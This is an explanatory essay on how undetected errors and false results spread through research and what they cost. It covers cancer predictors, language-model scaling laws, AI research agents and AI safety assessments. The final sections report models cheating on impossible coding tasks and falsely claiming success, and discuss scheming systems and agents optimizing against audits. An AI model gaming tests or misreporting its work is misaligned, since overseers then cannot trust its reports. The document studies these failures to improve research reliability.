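Hoessly describes the same pattern in medicine. A model that systematically overestimates patients' risks can have a negative net benefit, because doctors treat people who don't need treatment. If the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill, using them is on average at least as good as treating nobody.

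### Whether readers discount weak evidence

Researchers who know that many experiments go wrong may give each result so little weight that they rarely act on a false one, which would keep the loss from misplaced trust small. But they would need to discount each result by roughly the right amount, and experiments on how people handle evidence suggest that people often don't.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people single clues, of 16 different strengths, about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Participants treated very weak clues as about twice as strong as they were, and strong clues as weaker than they were. Only the second result fits the idea of cautious readers. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at clues that were right 64% of the time. Data from sports betting and stock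 options showed a similar pattern, with prices moving too much when news was probably uninformative.

The researchers' fitted curve gives a rough estimate of how people would treat a positive result from the faulty test. If the test worked as the team believes, a positive result would multiply the odds that the idea works by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. According to the curve, a typical participant would treat this as a factor of about 7. That would raise the odds in favor of the idea from 3:7 to about 3:1, so a cautious reader would still adopt it. The real test multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which isn't enough to make adoption worthwhile. The ordinary discount from 18 to 7 is too small because the bug has weakened the evidence without changing how it looks. The factor of 7 is only a rough guide, since the curve comes from a simple laboratory task and this is a different problem.

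Readers may trust AI systems more than they should. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read language models' answers and explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The study used older models, and users may have become more skeptical since, but participants could not tell from a normal explanation how likely an answer was to be right. Someone reading an agent's report has the same difficulty.

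*Pandora's Box* describes three projects that repeated studies from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Experts predicted well which findings would hold up, yet the findings that failed had more citations than those that succeeded. Researchers can apparently recognize a doubtful result and still use it, although some of those citations may have been critical. Experts can also judge only what is reported in a paper, which rarely includes a bug in the code.

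### Results that nobody uses

A false result that everyone ignores does no harm. If people use only a tenth of all results, chosen without regard to whether they are true, the gains and losses both shrink to a tenth and the formula keeps its sign. Producing the results still takes the same resources, so research as a whole becomes less worthwhile, but the harm from false results doesn't grow relative to the benefit from true ones.

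Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, used this idea to ask when scientists should repeat experiments. They observed that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five citations or fewer in their first three years. They then simulated a scientific community that either repeated every significant finding before publishing it or published first and repeated only the findings that attracted interest. The community discovered about the same number of true effects under both policies, but repeating every significant finding first required about ten extra experiments per 100 initial ones. When a very good theory guided the research, the extra effort reached nearly 40%.

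This is a good reason to concentrate checks on results that somebody is about to use, but not to skip those checks, because the simulated community always repeated an interesting finding before treating it as established. The simulation also assumed that each repeat gives a fresh chance to find the truth, but rerunning faulty code does not give one.

Another assumption is that interest in a finding doesn't depend on whether it is true. Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite evidence for this, but the citation counts in *Pandora's Box* suggest that false findings attract more interest, perhaps because they are more surprising. That could make the formula's result negative. In the example where the team catches half of its false results, the average gain is 0.8 and the average loss is 0.5, so the losses would exceed the gains if people were more than 1.6 times as likely to use a false result as a correct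 one.

Public health authorities rarely rely on a single study. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* makes this point against critics who feared that false findings would lead to costly and harmful measures. Expert panels weigh many studies and their weaknesses, and according to the article, the critics gave no clear example of a harmful measure. Weighing many studies protects against false findings when the studies are independent, unlike the civil war analyses that shared a leak.

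Inside a research project, people and agents often act on a result immediately. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let an agent improve an image recognition model through about 100 successive experiments. Within each step, the agent ran an experiment, then kept the change if it beat the best score so far and reversed it otherwise.

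### What unreliable scores are worth to an agent

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how much extra experiments are worth when their scores are unreliable. Its agents worked on 30 machine learning competitions that people had also entered. In one version of the system, each agent split the data and reported its own score. In the other, the system scored every candidate on the same data, whose labels the agents could not see. The table shows the agents' average percentile rank among the human competitors, measured on separate test data.

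| Hours of search | Agents report their own scores | Fixed, hidden scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 |

Even unreliable scores were useful at first. The agents that reported their own scores gained 13.4 points between the third hour and the 24th. Over the next 48 hours their performance fell slightly, well within the margin of error, while agents with reliable scoring gained 4.2 points. The self-reporting agents' last two days of experiments on eight processors were therefore worth about nothing, and less than nothing after subtracting the cost of running them.

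A likely explanation is that large improvements are available early and stand out despite the errors. Later, the real improvements are smaller, so the candidate that appears best is more often one whose score is too high.

Silent bugs account for only part of the gap between the two columns. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the lack of progress mainly to noise, such as a lucky split of the data that makes a poor candidate look good. But they also saw bugs in the agents' scoring code that produced perfect validation scores regardless of how the data were split. Such a score ended further progress, presumably because no correctly scored candidate could beat it.

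### How much later work corrects

Correcting a false result sooner limits the loss from acting on it. Suppose the loss, L, grows by 1 each month until somebody discovers the error. If that takes five months, L is 5, and the team that catches only a tenth of its false results beforehand loses on average. If it takes one month, L is 1, and the team gains on average even if it catches none beforehand.

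Some fields have stages that catch errors. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* argues that false positives in laboratory cancer research do limited damage as long as something stops them before patient trials begin. A machine learning team can add a similar stage by trying a new method on a small scale before committing to it.

Once a false finding is in the literature, correction is slow and incomplete. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate. Citations of these papers fell by an average of 14% compared with the expected trend, from about 24 a year to 21, and the gap widened over time. Other events might explain part of the decline, but some of the remaining citations are critical, so reliance on the findings probably fell by more than 14%.

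Even a formal retraction often has little effect. In *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, 621 of the 792 retracted papers that had citations (78%) were cited at least once after retraction. About 30% had more citations after retraction than before.

Machine learning may be worse at correcting its record than fields that rely on journals. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that its largest conferences generally have no procedure for attaching corrections to published papers or forcing retractions. In one example, a researcher found that a new training method had seemed better than the standard one because its developers had tuned the standard one badly. He described this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. In another, an influential OpenAI paper presented a formula as exact when it gives only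 an upper limit. Later papers relied on the formula, and as far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether the correct calculation would change the original results.

Correction also depends on researchers publishing negative results. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models a community that keeps testing a claim until it accepts or rejects it. In one version, tests wrongly support a false claim 5% of the time and miss a true one 40% of the time. The community will probably accept a false claim unless researchers publish negative results at least 20% as often as positive ones.

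### Mistakes that lead to good ideas

A wrong result can lead to a useful discovery. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had developed a way to choose which weights to remove from a language model to make it smaller. The method worked inconsistently and sometimes failed badly, so the team asked an AI agent to find out why. The agent showed that the method was mathematically flawed beyond repair. It also discovered a different and more effective technique while studying the damage that removing weights does.

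The benefit in this case came from finding the mistake, so it supports detection. People have no reason to look for an explanation when an error goes undetected. An undetected error can still lead a team to a good result, just as the faulty word vectors from Gensim did better than the corrected ones on some tasks.

In the example with an average value of −0.1, 18% of all results are false and uncaught. To bring the average up to zero, these results would need to produce unexpected benefits worth an average of 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.56 each. More than half of them would have to lead the team to an idea that it would not otherwise have had and that is as valuable as a correct result. Correct results can also prompt new ideas, which raises the requirement further.

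### A false negative that closes a promising line

So far the main danger has been adopting something that doesn't work. A false negative, which makes a good idea look bad, can be harmless or very harmful depending on what people would have done without the test. The road-sign team dropped mirroring because of a bug. If the team would not have used mirroring anyway, it ended up with the same model it would have had without the experiment, and lost only the effort of running it. A sound experiment would have led to a gain of one percentage point.

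The result is different when the team would have adopted the idea without a test. Suppose an idea has a 60% chance of working, with a gain or loss of 10 as before. Adopting it without a test is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2. The team believes that its test detects 90% of the ideas that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't, so it expects 5.4 − 0.2 = +5.2 from following the result. If a bug lowers the detection of working ideas to 30%, the real value is 1.8 − 0.2 = +1.6, which is 0.4 less than adopting the idea without a test. Someone who knew about the bug would adopt the idea even after a negative result, since it would still have a 52.5% chance of working.

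In medical screening, a false negative can do more harm than a false positive. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* repeats an example from the statistician Jerzy Neyman about X-ray screening for tuberculosis. A false positive may cause anxiety until further tests rule out the disease. A patient with a false negative misses early treatment and may infect others.

In research, a false negative is also harder to correct than a false positive, because a team that abandons a good method collects no more data on it, while a team that adopts a useless one has repeated chances to notice that it doesn't help. Abandoning a good method also means losing the improvements the team would have made later, which can be worth far more than the first version.

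Even a crash can lead somebody to abandon a promising method if they misread it. An agent that Zimmer and colleagues used ran out of memory while testing a method and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". It later found that the code was storing a large matrix unnecessarily, and once it fixed this, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. The crash was easy to notice, and it would have wasted only one run if the agent had not treated it as evidence about the method. Zimmer and colleagues now instruct their agents to investigate a crash and repeat the run before discarding an idea.

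Safdar and Saadeldin's agent shows how lasting a rejection can be. It never went back to build on a version of the model it had abandoned, even when it had stopped making progress. After a bold idea failed, it proposed only small changes for several turns, so one false negative could have made it less likely to try a whole family of related ideas.

The agent did retry some techniques, including mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images. Turning mixup off had raised accuracy by 0.68 points in a small model on an easy dataset, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points in a larger model on a harder one. The agent had been right to reject mixup originally, and the rejection became a false negative only when the agent carried it over to the new conditions. It did not reconsider such decisions until people told it to retune the training settings for the larger scale. Safdar and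 Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each decision was made and repeating the most important tests whenever those conditions change.

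## How false conclusions spread and what they have cost

Researchers build on earlier results, so one false conclusion can mislead people who never saw the experiment behind it. They may reuse the experiment's data or code, as at least a dozen teams did with the faulty cancer microbiome table, or choose their next project based on its conclusion. The total loss depends on how many later results hold only if the false one is true, and on how long people keep relying on it.

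### Chains of results

Suppose, for illustration, that a conclusion depends on 14 earlier results, all of which must be right, and that each has a 5% chance of containing an undetected error. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 14 results are sound is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Someone could reasonably trust any one of the results, but the conclusion is slightly more likely than not to depend on an error. For a 90% chance that all 14 are sound, each result's chance of error would have to be below 0.75%.

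Real research is usually less fragile than this. Many errors leave a result's conclusion true. If only one error in five makes the conclusion false, the chance of a false conclusion is 1% per result, and the probability that all 14 conclusions hold is 87%. Research is also rarely a pure chain, because some results support the same point and can replace one another. A team may also discover a false result when an experiment that relies on it fails, though the team may blame its new idea instead.

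### Errors that experiments share

The 49% figure also assumes that the errors are independent. If all 14 results come from one evaluation script, and the only possible error is a bug that has a 5% chance of being in that script, there is a 95% chance that all 14 are sound. The chain is then more likely to hold, but if the bug is present, all 14 results are wrong and may still agree perfectly with one another.

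Agreement between experiments is therefore weaker evidence when they share code. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. An experiment will always confirm the claim if it is true, and has a 10% chance of confirming it if it is false. Half of that 10% comes from the chance of a bug in shared code, which would make every experiment using that code confirm the claim. The rest comes from causes that differ between experiments. The table shows how likely the claim is to be true after different sets of experiments all confirm it.

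| Experiments that confirm the claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| One | 90.9% |
| Three, each with its own code | 99.9% |
| Three with the same code | 95.2% |
| Ten with the same code | 95.2% |
| Three with the same code and one with new code | 99.5% |

Once three experiments that share code have supported a claim, a bug in that code is almost the only way the claim could still be false. Seven more experiments with the same code can't rule out such a bug, so one experiment with independently written code provides much stronger evidence.

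### The Duke cancer predictors

A shared fault of this kind affected the treatment of cancer patients at Duke University. Doctors often can't tell in advance which chemotherapy drug will help a patient. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published a method intended to predict this from the activity of the patient's genes. For each drug, they chose the laboratory-grown cancer cells known to be most sensitive and most resistant to it. They then used the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups to build a model that classified patients' tumors.

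Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the Duke team's method, so two statisticians there, Baggerly and Coombes, tried to reproduce it. They reported their findings for several drugs in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009). In the data table, each gene published for one of the drugs, cisplatin, was one row above the gene the model used. The published genes did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones, but the genes one row down separated them clearly. With those genes and the Duke team's own software, the statisticians could reproduce the published figure exactly.

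After this shift, 41 of the 45 listed genes matched. The shift could not explain the other four, which the Duke paper had singled out as biological evidence that the cisplatin predictor made sense. Two of those four were not on the type of chip that produced the data.

Other errors affected the labels. The software identified groups by 0 and 1 instead of by name, which made it easy to swap "sensitive" and "resistant". Baggerly and Coombes found at least one such swap for every drug they could check in more than one source. A swap makes an otherwise working predictor recommend a drug to the patients least likely to benefit from it.

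For the drug doxorubicin, only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and some were labeled both sensitive and resistant. The Duke team published a correction and posted a new list of 95 samples, but 15 of these were repeats, six of them with contradictory labels.

The published AUC for the cyclophosphamide predictions was still an excellent 0.943, but the statisticians' closest reconstruction gave 0.348, which is worse than guessing. The drug works only after the body has processed it and has no direct effect on cells in a dish, so the laboratory data could not have shown which patients would respond. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the general method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

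They suggest that people missed such simple mistakes because nobody has intuitions about a combination of 50 genes, whereas a doctor may know from experience that a high value on a single test is a bad sign. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the original study. Follow-up papers extended the method to more drugs, and one reported that the method could have raised the response rate in a European breast cancer trial from 44% to 70%. Because these follow-up papers shared authors, software and some mistakes, they gave the method less support than they seemed to.

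### Why finding the errors did not stop the trials

Outsiders found serious errors early, but Duke went ahead with clinical trials based on the results. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the MD Anderson statisticians questioned the Duke team from November 2006 until communication broke off in June 2007. The first of three trials that used the predictors to choose patients' drugs began enrolling that month. The statisticians published their objections later that year, and the Duke team replied that the method was sound.

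Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes had published their longer paper and the National Cancer Institute had raised concerns. The university asked two outside statisticians for a review. In November, during the review, Baggerly sent Duke a report showing that all the validation samples in newly posted data were mislabeled. Duke's leaders did not give the report to the reviewers because they feared it would bias them. The reviewers also believed that no trial was using the predictor for the drug pemetrexed, though one was. They judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and the trials restarted in February 2010.

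The National Cancer Institute then obtained the data and code for cisplatin and could not reproduce the published results. Duke suspended the trials again in July 2010, by which time they had enrolled 127 of a planned 467 patients. In October, Duke reported that several validation datasets were corrupt. The predictions matched the altered measurements of drug response but were unrelated to the original ones. Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011.

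### Errors and misconduct

The Duke case is only partly an example of silent bugs. In *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the US government's Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had altered datasets to make predictors look more accurate, including by reversing the recorded responses of 24 of 133 subjects in one manuscript. It also found that he had claimed in a grant application that six of 33 patients responded to a drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. Potti settled without admitting or denying the findings.

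The shifted rows were probably honest mistakes, since naming the wrong genes gained the team nothing. The swapped labels are harder to judge, because some of the misconduct also involved reversed labels. False validation data helped persuade people that the predictors worked, so coding errors do not account for the whole loss. But the errors Baggerly and Coombes found were enough to make the published evidence unreliable, whatever caused them.

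The harm to patients is also uncertain. Duke's ethics board understood that the predictors only chose between standard treatments. If the predictions were no better than chance, patients received an arbitrarily chosen standard drug, which may not have been much worse than ordinary care. If the swapped labels were the method's only flaw, it would have steered patients toward the worse drug.

Other losses are better documented. A Duke official told the Institute of Medicine in 2011 that the university expected to fully or partly retract about two thirds of 40 papers that Potti had co-authored. Duke also settled a lawsuit with eight patients and their families on confidential terms, according to WUNC's *Duke University Settles With Cancer Patients After Genetic Research Scandal* (2015). The losses from acting on false results can far exceed the cost of the experiments, but this case gives no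 value for L that would apply elsewhere.

### How large to make a language model

The second case involves no misconduct but may involve much more money. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to decide how large a language model to train and on how much text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. If the number of operations is fixed, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text.

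In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models and found that loss falls predictably as model size, data and computing power grow. They concluded that it is most efficient to train very large models on relatively little data. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text.

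Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the computing power. With 1,000 times the computing power, the earlier advice was to make the model 166 times as large and train it on about six times as much text, while the later advice was to increase both by a factor of 32.

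By then, several developers had trained models of very different sizes on about 300 billion tokens each, in line with the earlier advice. The largest, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model called Gopher and used four times as much text. The two took about the same computing power to train, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Because it was smaller, it also needed less computation for every answer.

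### Why the first scaling law was wrong

Both teams described the best model size as proportional to a power of the computing budget. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent at 0.88, or 0.73 after correcting for the number of tokens processed in each training step. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.5 and suspected that the difference came from the learning rate, which developers normally lower during training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its runs, so the rate had barely fallen when shorter runs ended.

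Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the first result and then removing its possible causes one at a time. The table shows the exponent on one of their two datasets.

| Version of the experiment | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 |
| Computation in the last layer counted | 0.706 |
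| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 |
| Learning rate schedule matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, learning rate constant | 0.497 |

The learning rate schedule made little difference, and the final version agreed with Hoffmann and colleagues without lowering the rate during training. The other three changes closed most of the gap. The first was to count the computation in the model's last layer, which turns its internal values into predictions. Kaplan and colleagues had left this layer out, which understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

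The second change concerns warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually. Warmup had lasted for the same number of steps in every run, so small models needed extra text to get past it. The third change concerns the number of tokens processed per step, which had been about half a million in every run and left the small models with only a few hundred steps. All three original choices distorted the results most for small models. The team then drew a line through those results and extended it to much larger models, so an error in its slope became a very large error in the recommended size.

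Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give more weight to the counting problem. They simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. This alone gave exponents close to those of the Kaplan study. The two explanations overlap because both involve parts of the model that make up a large share of a small network and a tiny share of a big one.

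This was more a methodological error than a bug. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately left out the embedding parameters because the trends looked cleaner without them, and they chose the warmup to suit long runs. The program probably did what they intended. Porian and colleagues' reproduction shows that rerunning the code would have given the same wrong exponent.

### A bug in the correction

The paper that corrected the advice contained a real silent bug. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best size in three ways. The third was to fit a formula with five unknown constants to the losses of their models:

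loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. A program adjusted the constants step by step to reduce the gap between the formula and the measured losses.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) didn't have the original data for *Chinchilla Scaling*, so they recovered 240 of the measurements from the positions and colors of dots in a published figure. The original paper's formula fitted these measurements badly. That paper had also reported a scaling exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs, when fewer than 500 had been done.

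The original team confirmed that the error came from its code averaging the gaps over all the models instead of adding them up. Both calculations have the same best answer, but averaging makes every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped early because the remaining improvements looked negligible. It also stopped early each time the team repeated the fit to measure its uncertainty, so the answers hardly varied and the wrong estimate looked extremely precise.

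Taken literally, the faulty formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla. The team's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio it had used to train Chinchilla, and Besiroglu and colleagues also got about 20 after repairing the fit. The main conclusion survived because not all of the team's methods used the faulty code. But other researchers had used the formula's constants, for example to study how to divide spending between training a model and running it.

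Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another harmless inconsistency. The reported model sizes differed from those implied by the models' designs by up to 15.2%, but the recommended ratio stayed at about 20 whichever sizes they used. When they deliberately distorted the sizes, multiplying all of them by a constant left the trend unchanged, but adding a constant to each one changed it. This helps explain why leaving out some parameters had misled the first team, since the omission mattered much more for small models than for large ones.

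A third problem may affect many laboratories. Another of the three methods fits a symmetrical parabola to the losses of models of different sizes, although the true curve is usually lopsided. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams at Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used this method. Because their results would share its bias, agreement among them would not reveal it.

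Czech and colleagues tested a method for estimating the best amount of training text, using published data for Meta's Llama 3. The method overestimated the amount by about 60%. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, this would waste 6.5% of the computing power, or about $1.4 million (with an uncertainty range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Most of the error came from the choice of model sizes in the experiment, and removing the unsuitable measurements almost eliminated it.

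### What the oversized models cost

The repaired formula gives a rough idea of what the first scaling law cost. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it is

loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366.

For Gopher, the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.13, so most of the avoidable loss came from training on too little text. The formula also gives the computing power a well-proportioned model would have needed to reach the same loss.

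| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computing power needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | About 60% of the amount used |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | About 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | About 35% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | About 100% |

The last column is approximate because the formula comes from smaller models trained on one developer's data. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run the models after training. To reduce that compute, developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens of text per parameter, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes. If that compute is included, the early models were even further from the best size.

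If these estimates are about right, the false conclusion wasted between a third and two thirds of the computing power used to train some of the most expensive models of their time. But this compares the 2020 advice with the correct advice, so it doesn't show whether the advice was worse than none at all. The same paper had correctly shown that larger training runs bring predictable improvements. Without it, developers might have built smaller and weaker models, or hesitated to spend so much. They were probably much better off with the paper than without it, despite its false conclusion.

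The error was also easier to correct than many others because developers kept training large models and could quickly see that a better recipe worked. Researchers have been slower to agree on what caused it. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the first team's mistake to measuring models before they had finished training, which is close to the explanation that Porian and colleagues tested and rejected.

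### Counting the research that AI agents do

Undetected errors also complicate estimates of how much research AI agents contribute. The average value of a result, pV − uL, can be negative, in which case adding more agents does harm. A simple estimate excludes this possibility because it multiplies the amount of work the agents do by a discount between 0 and 1 for lower quality, which can make their contribution small but never negative. For example, if 1,000 agents are each worth 0.3 of a human researcher, the estimate is that they add the equivalent of 300 researchers.

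Suppose, again for illustration, that 80% of the agents' results are correct, a correct result gains 1, and acting on a false one loses 5. Suppose also that human reviewers have time to check 500 results and catch every false one they check. A checked result is worth 0.8 on average, because reviewers discard the false ones without loss. Acting on an unchecked result is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average.

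| Results produced | Unchecked | Total value if people act on unchecked results | Total value if they leave them unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 100 | 400 |
| 3,000 | 2,500 | −100 | 400 |

A discount of 0.05 would give the right total at 2,000 results, but no discount between 0 and 1 would at 3,000. The agents are equally reliable in every row, and the total falls only because they produce more results than the reviewers can review.

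The last column shows that the loss is avoidable. A team that knows its agents' error rate can ignore any results it hasn't checked, in which case extra agents add only their running costs. For a careful team, the realistic danger is therefore that useful output stops growing, not that the total turns negative. The total turns negative when people don't know the error rate, or when agents build on one another's results before anyone has checked them.

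Reviewers could also do better than 400 by checking the 500 most valuable of the 3,000 results. But if they discard the false ones without replacing them, they have to judge value before knowing which results are true, and the most impressive results are more likely to contain bugs.

Automatic checks that take few resources to run would raise the limit much more. If they caught half of the false results among the 2,500 that people can't review, each of the 2,500 would be worth an average of 0.8 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.3, and the total would rise from −100 to 1,150. This assumes that the checks rarely reject correct results and that each false result does no more harm when there are many of them.

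The example also depends on L. If L were 1 instead of 5, each unchecked result would be worth +0.6, and an ordinary discount would work well enough.

A task success rate isn't enough for this calculation. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That figure does not show whether the other 54% ended in a crash, an admission of failure or a plausible wrong answer.

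With the same illustrative gains and losses, 100 such tasks would be worth 46 if every failure were obvious. If people acted on the results of nine silent failures, the total would fall to 1, and ten would bring it to −4. Acting on fewer than a fifth of the failures would therefore cancel the value of all the successes. In the RECLAIM reproduction tests, failures that could end with a plausible number outnumbered obvious ones by more than two to one. Those agents were weaker and their tasks were different, so the proportion may not apply to OpenAI's agents. To estimate the contribution of OpenAI's agents usefully, we would need to know what share of their failures look like successes and what share of those researchers catch before using them.

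## Undetected errors in evidence about AI safety

Companies test a new AI system for dangerous behavior before releasing it, and may release it because the results are reassuring. If a reassuring result is false, the loss L includes any harm the system does in use, which could far exceed the losses in the earlier examples. If acting on a false result loses 1,000 times what acting on a correct one gains, the earlier formula implies that more than 99.9% of accepted results must be correct for people to gain on average.

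The system may also be in use before anyone finds the mistake. In May 2025 Anthropic published safety tests of two new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with the wrong figures for a test that gave the models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic (2025) published the correct figures on August 5, in a document about its next model, and corrected the original on September 2. This was one test among many and probably didn't decide the release, but the models had been in use for more than two months before the correct figures appeared.

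A company loses nothing extra by believing a false result if it would have released the system anyway. For this reason, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, has argued that safety assessments are not yet critical, since catastrophe from current models seems unlikely even without test results. The argument below concerns more capable systems, for which catastrophe would no longer seem unlikely without those results.

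### Judgments that nobody can check directly

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to hand over to AI agents the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, known as alignment research. Each generation of agents would help study the next, more capable one. The work would end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If that probability is high enough, people would deploy the system, and it would join the research on its successor.

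Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could produce a convincing but wrong assessment even if the agents are not scheming and do not sabotage this research. They set aside the separate possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system.

The first premise is that researchers can't measure the safety of a powerful system directly, because nobody can safely put it where it could cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal values, and then judge what these imply about the system in real use.

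The next premise is that people are bad at some of these judgments. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgment of the answer is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Reviewers will therefore miss errors in such judgments, whether people or agents make them. Agents that learn from human ratings will also learn the raters' mistakes.

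Other sciences have survived bad judgment because later work corrected it. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. The final premise is that safety research can't count on this, because people may deploy a dangerous system before a later result exposes the error.

Undetected errors are most dangerous when they make a system look safer than it is, since errors in the other direction mostly cause delay. Flawed judgment alone doesn't guarantee that errors will go in the dangerous direction. But researchers look harder for bugs when a result is unwelcome, and a developer that wants to release a system usually won't welcome a bad safety score.

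### Why errors may be harder to see in AI-run research

Research by humans has undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find. One is that training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Another is that agents make mistakes no person would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model under study.

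Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. AI agents also produce far more research than people do, which makes the connections between results harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly. Aligning a system much more capable than people might also require arguments that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Shared mistakes already occur. In Litvak's test, all 11 AI reviewers missed the same seven planted errors. The need for arguments beyond human understanding is a guess about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But the developers caught those failures, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors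 are still fairly easy to catch, though they predict that the errors will become harder to see.

### Sound results that add up to a wrong answer

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next AI system is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how agents come to behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them fails, just as a bug in a shared script can invalidate every experiment that uses it. But a shared assumption is harder to detect than shared code.

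These connections can also change. If a new system gains an ability, all the earlier studies that depended on it lacking that ability lose their value at once. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify the connections, but a person or an agent would have to choose the papers, and that choice would also be hard to check.

In the online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter compared undetected errors in AI safety evidence to the pricing of bundled loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how likely the loans were to default together. Each model was reasonable for those years, but the combined position was catastrophically wrong when prices fell. Testing on held-out data would not have helped, because that data came from the same years.

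### What the critics reject

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) argue in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, that not all alignment research is hard to supervise. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small language models out of ten known faults, including deception and flattery, and scored every attempt on benchmarks chosen in advance. They call this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective score, rather than a person's open-ended judgment, determines whether a fix works. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

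The study also found that when agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In another experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on an automated behavior audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent had been optimizing for that same audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a score on an unseen test.

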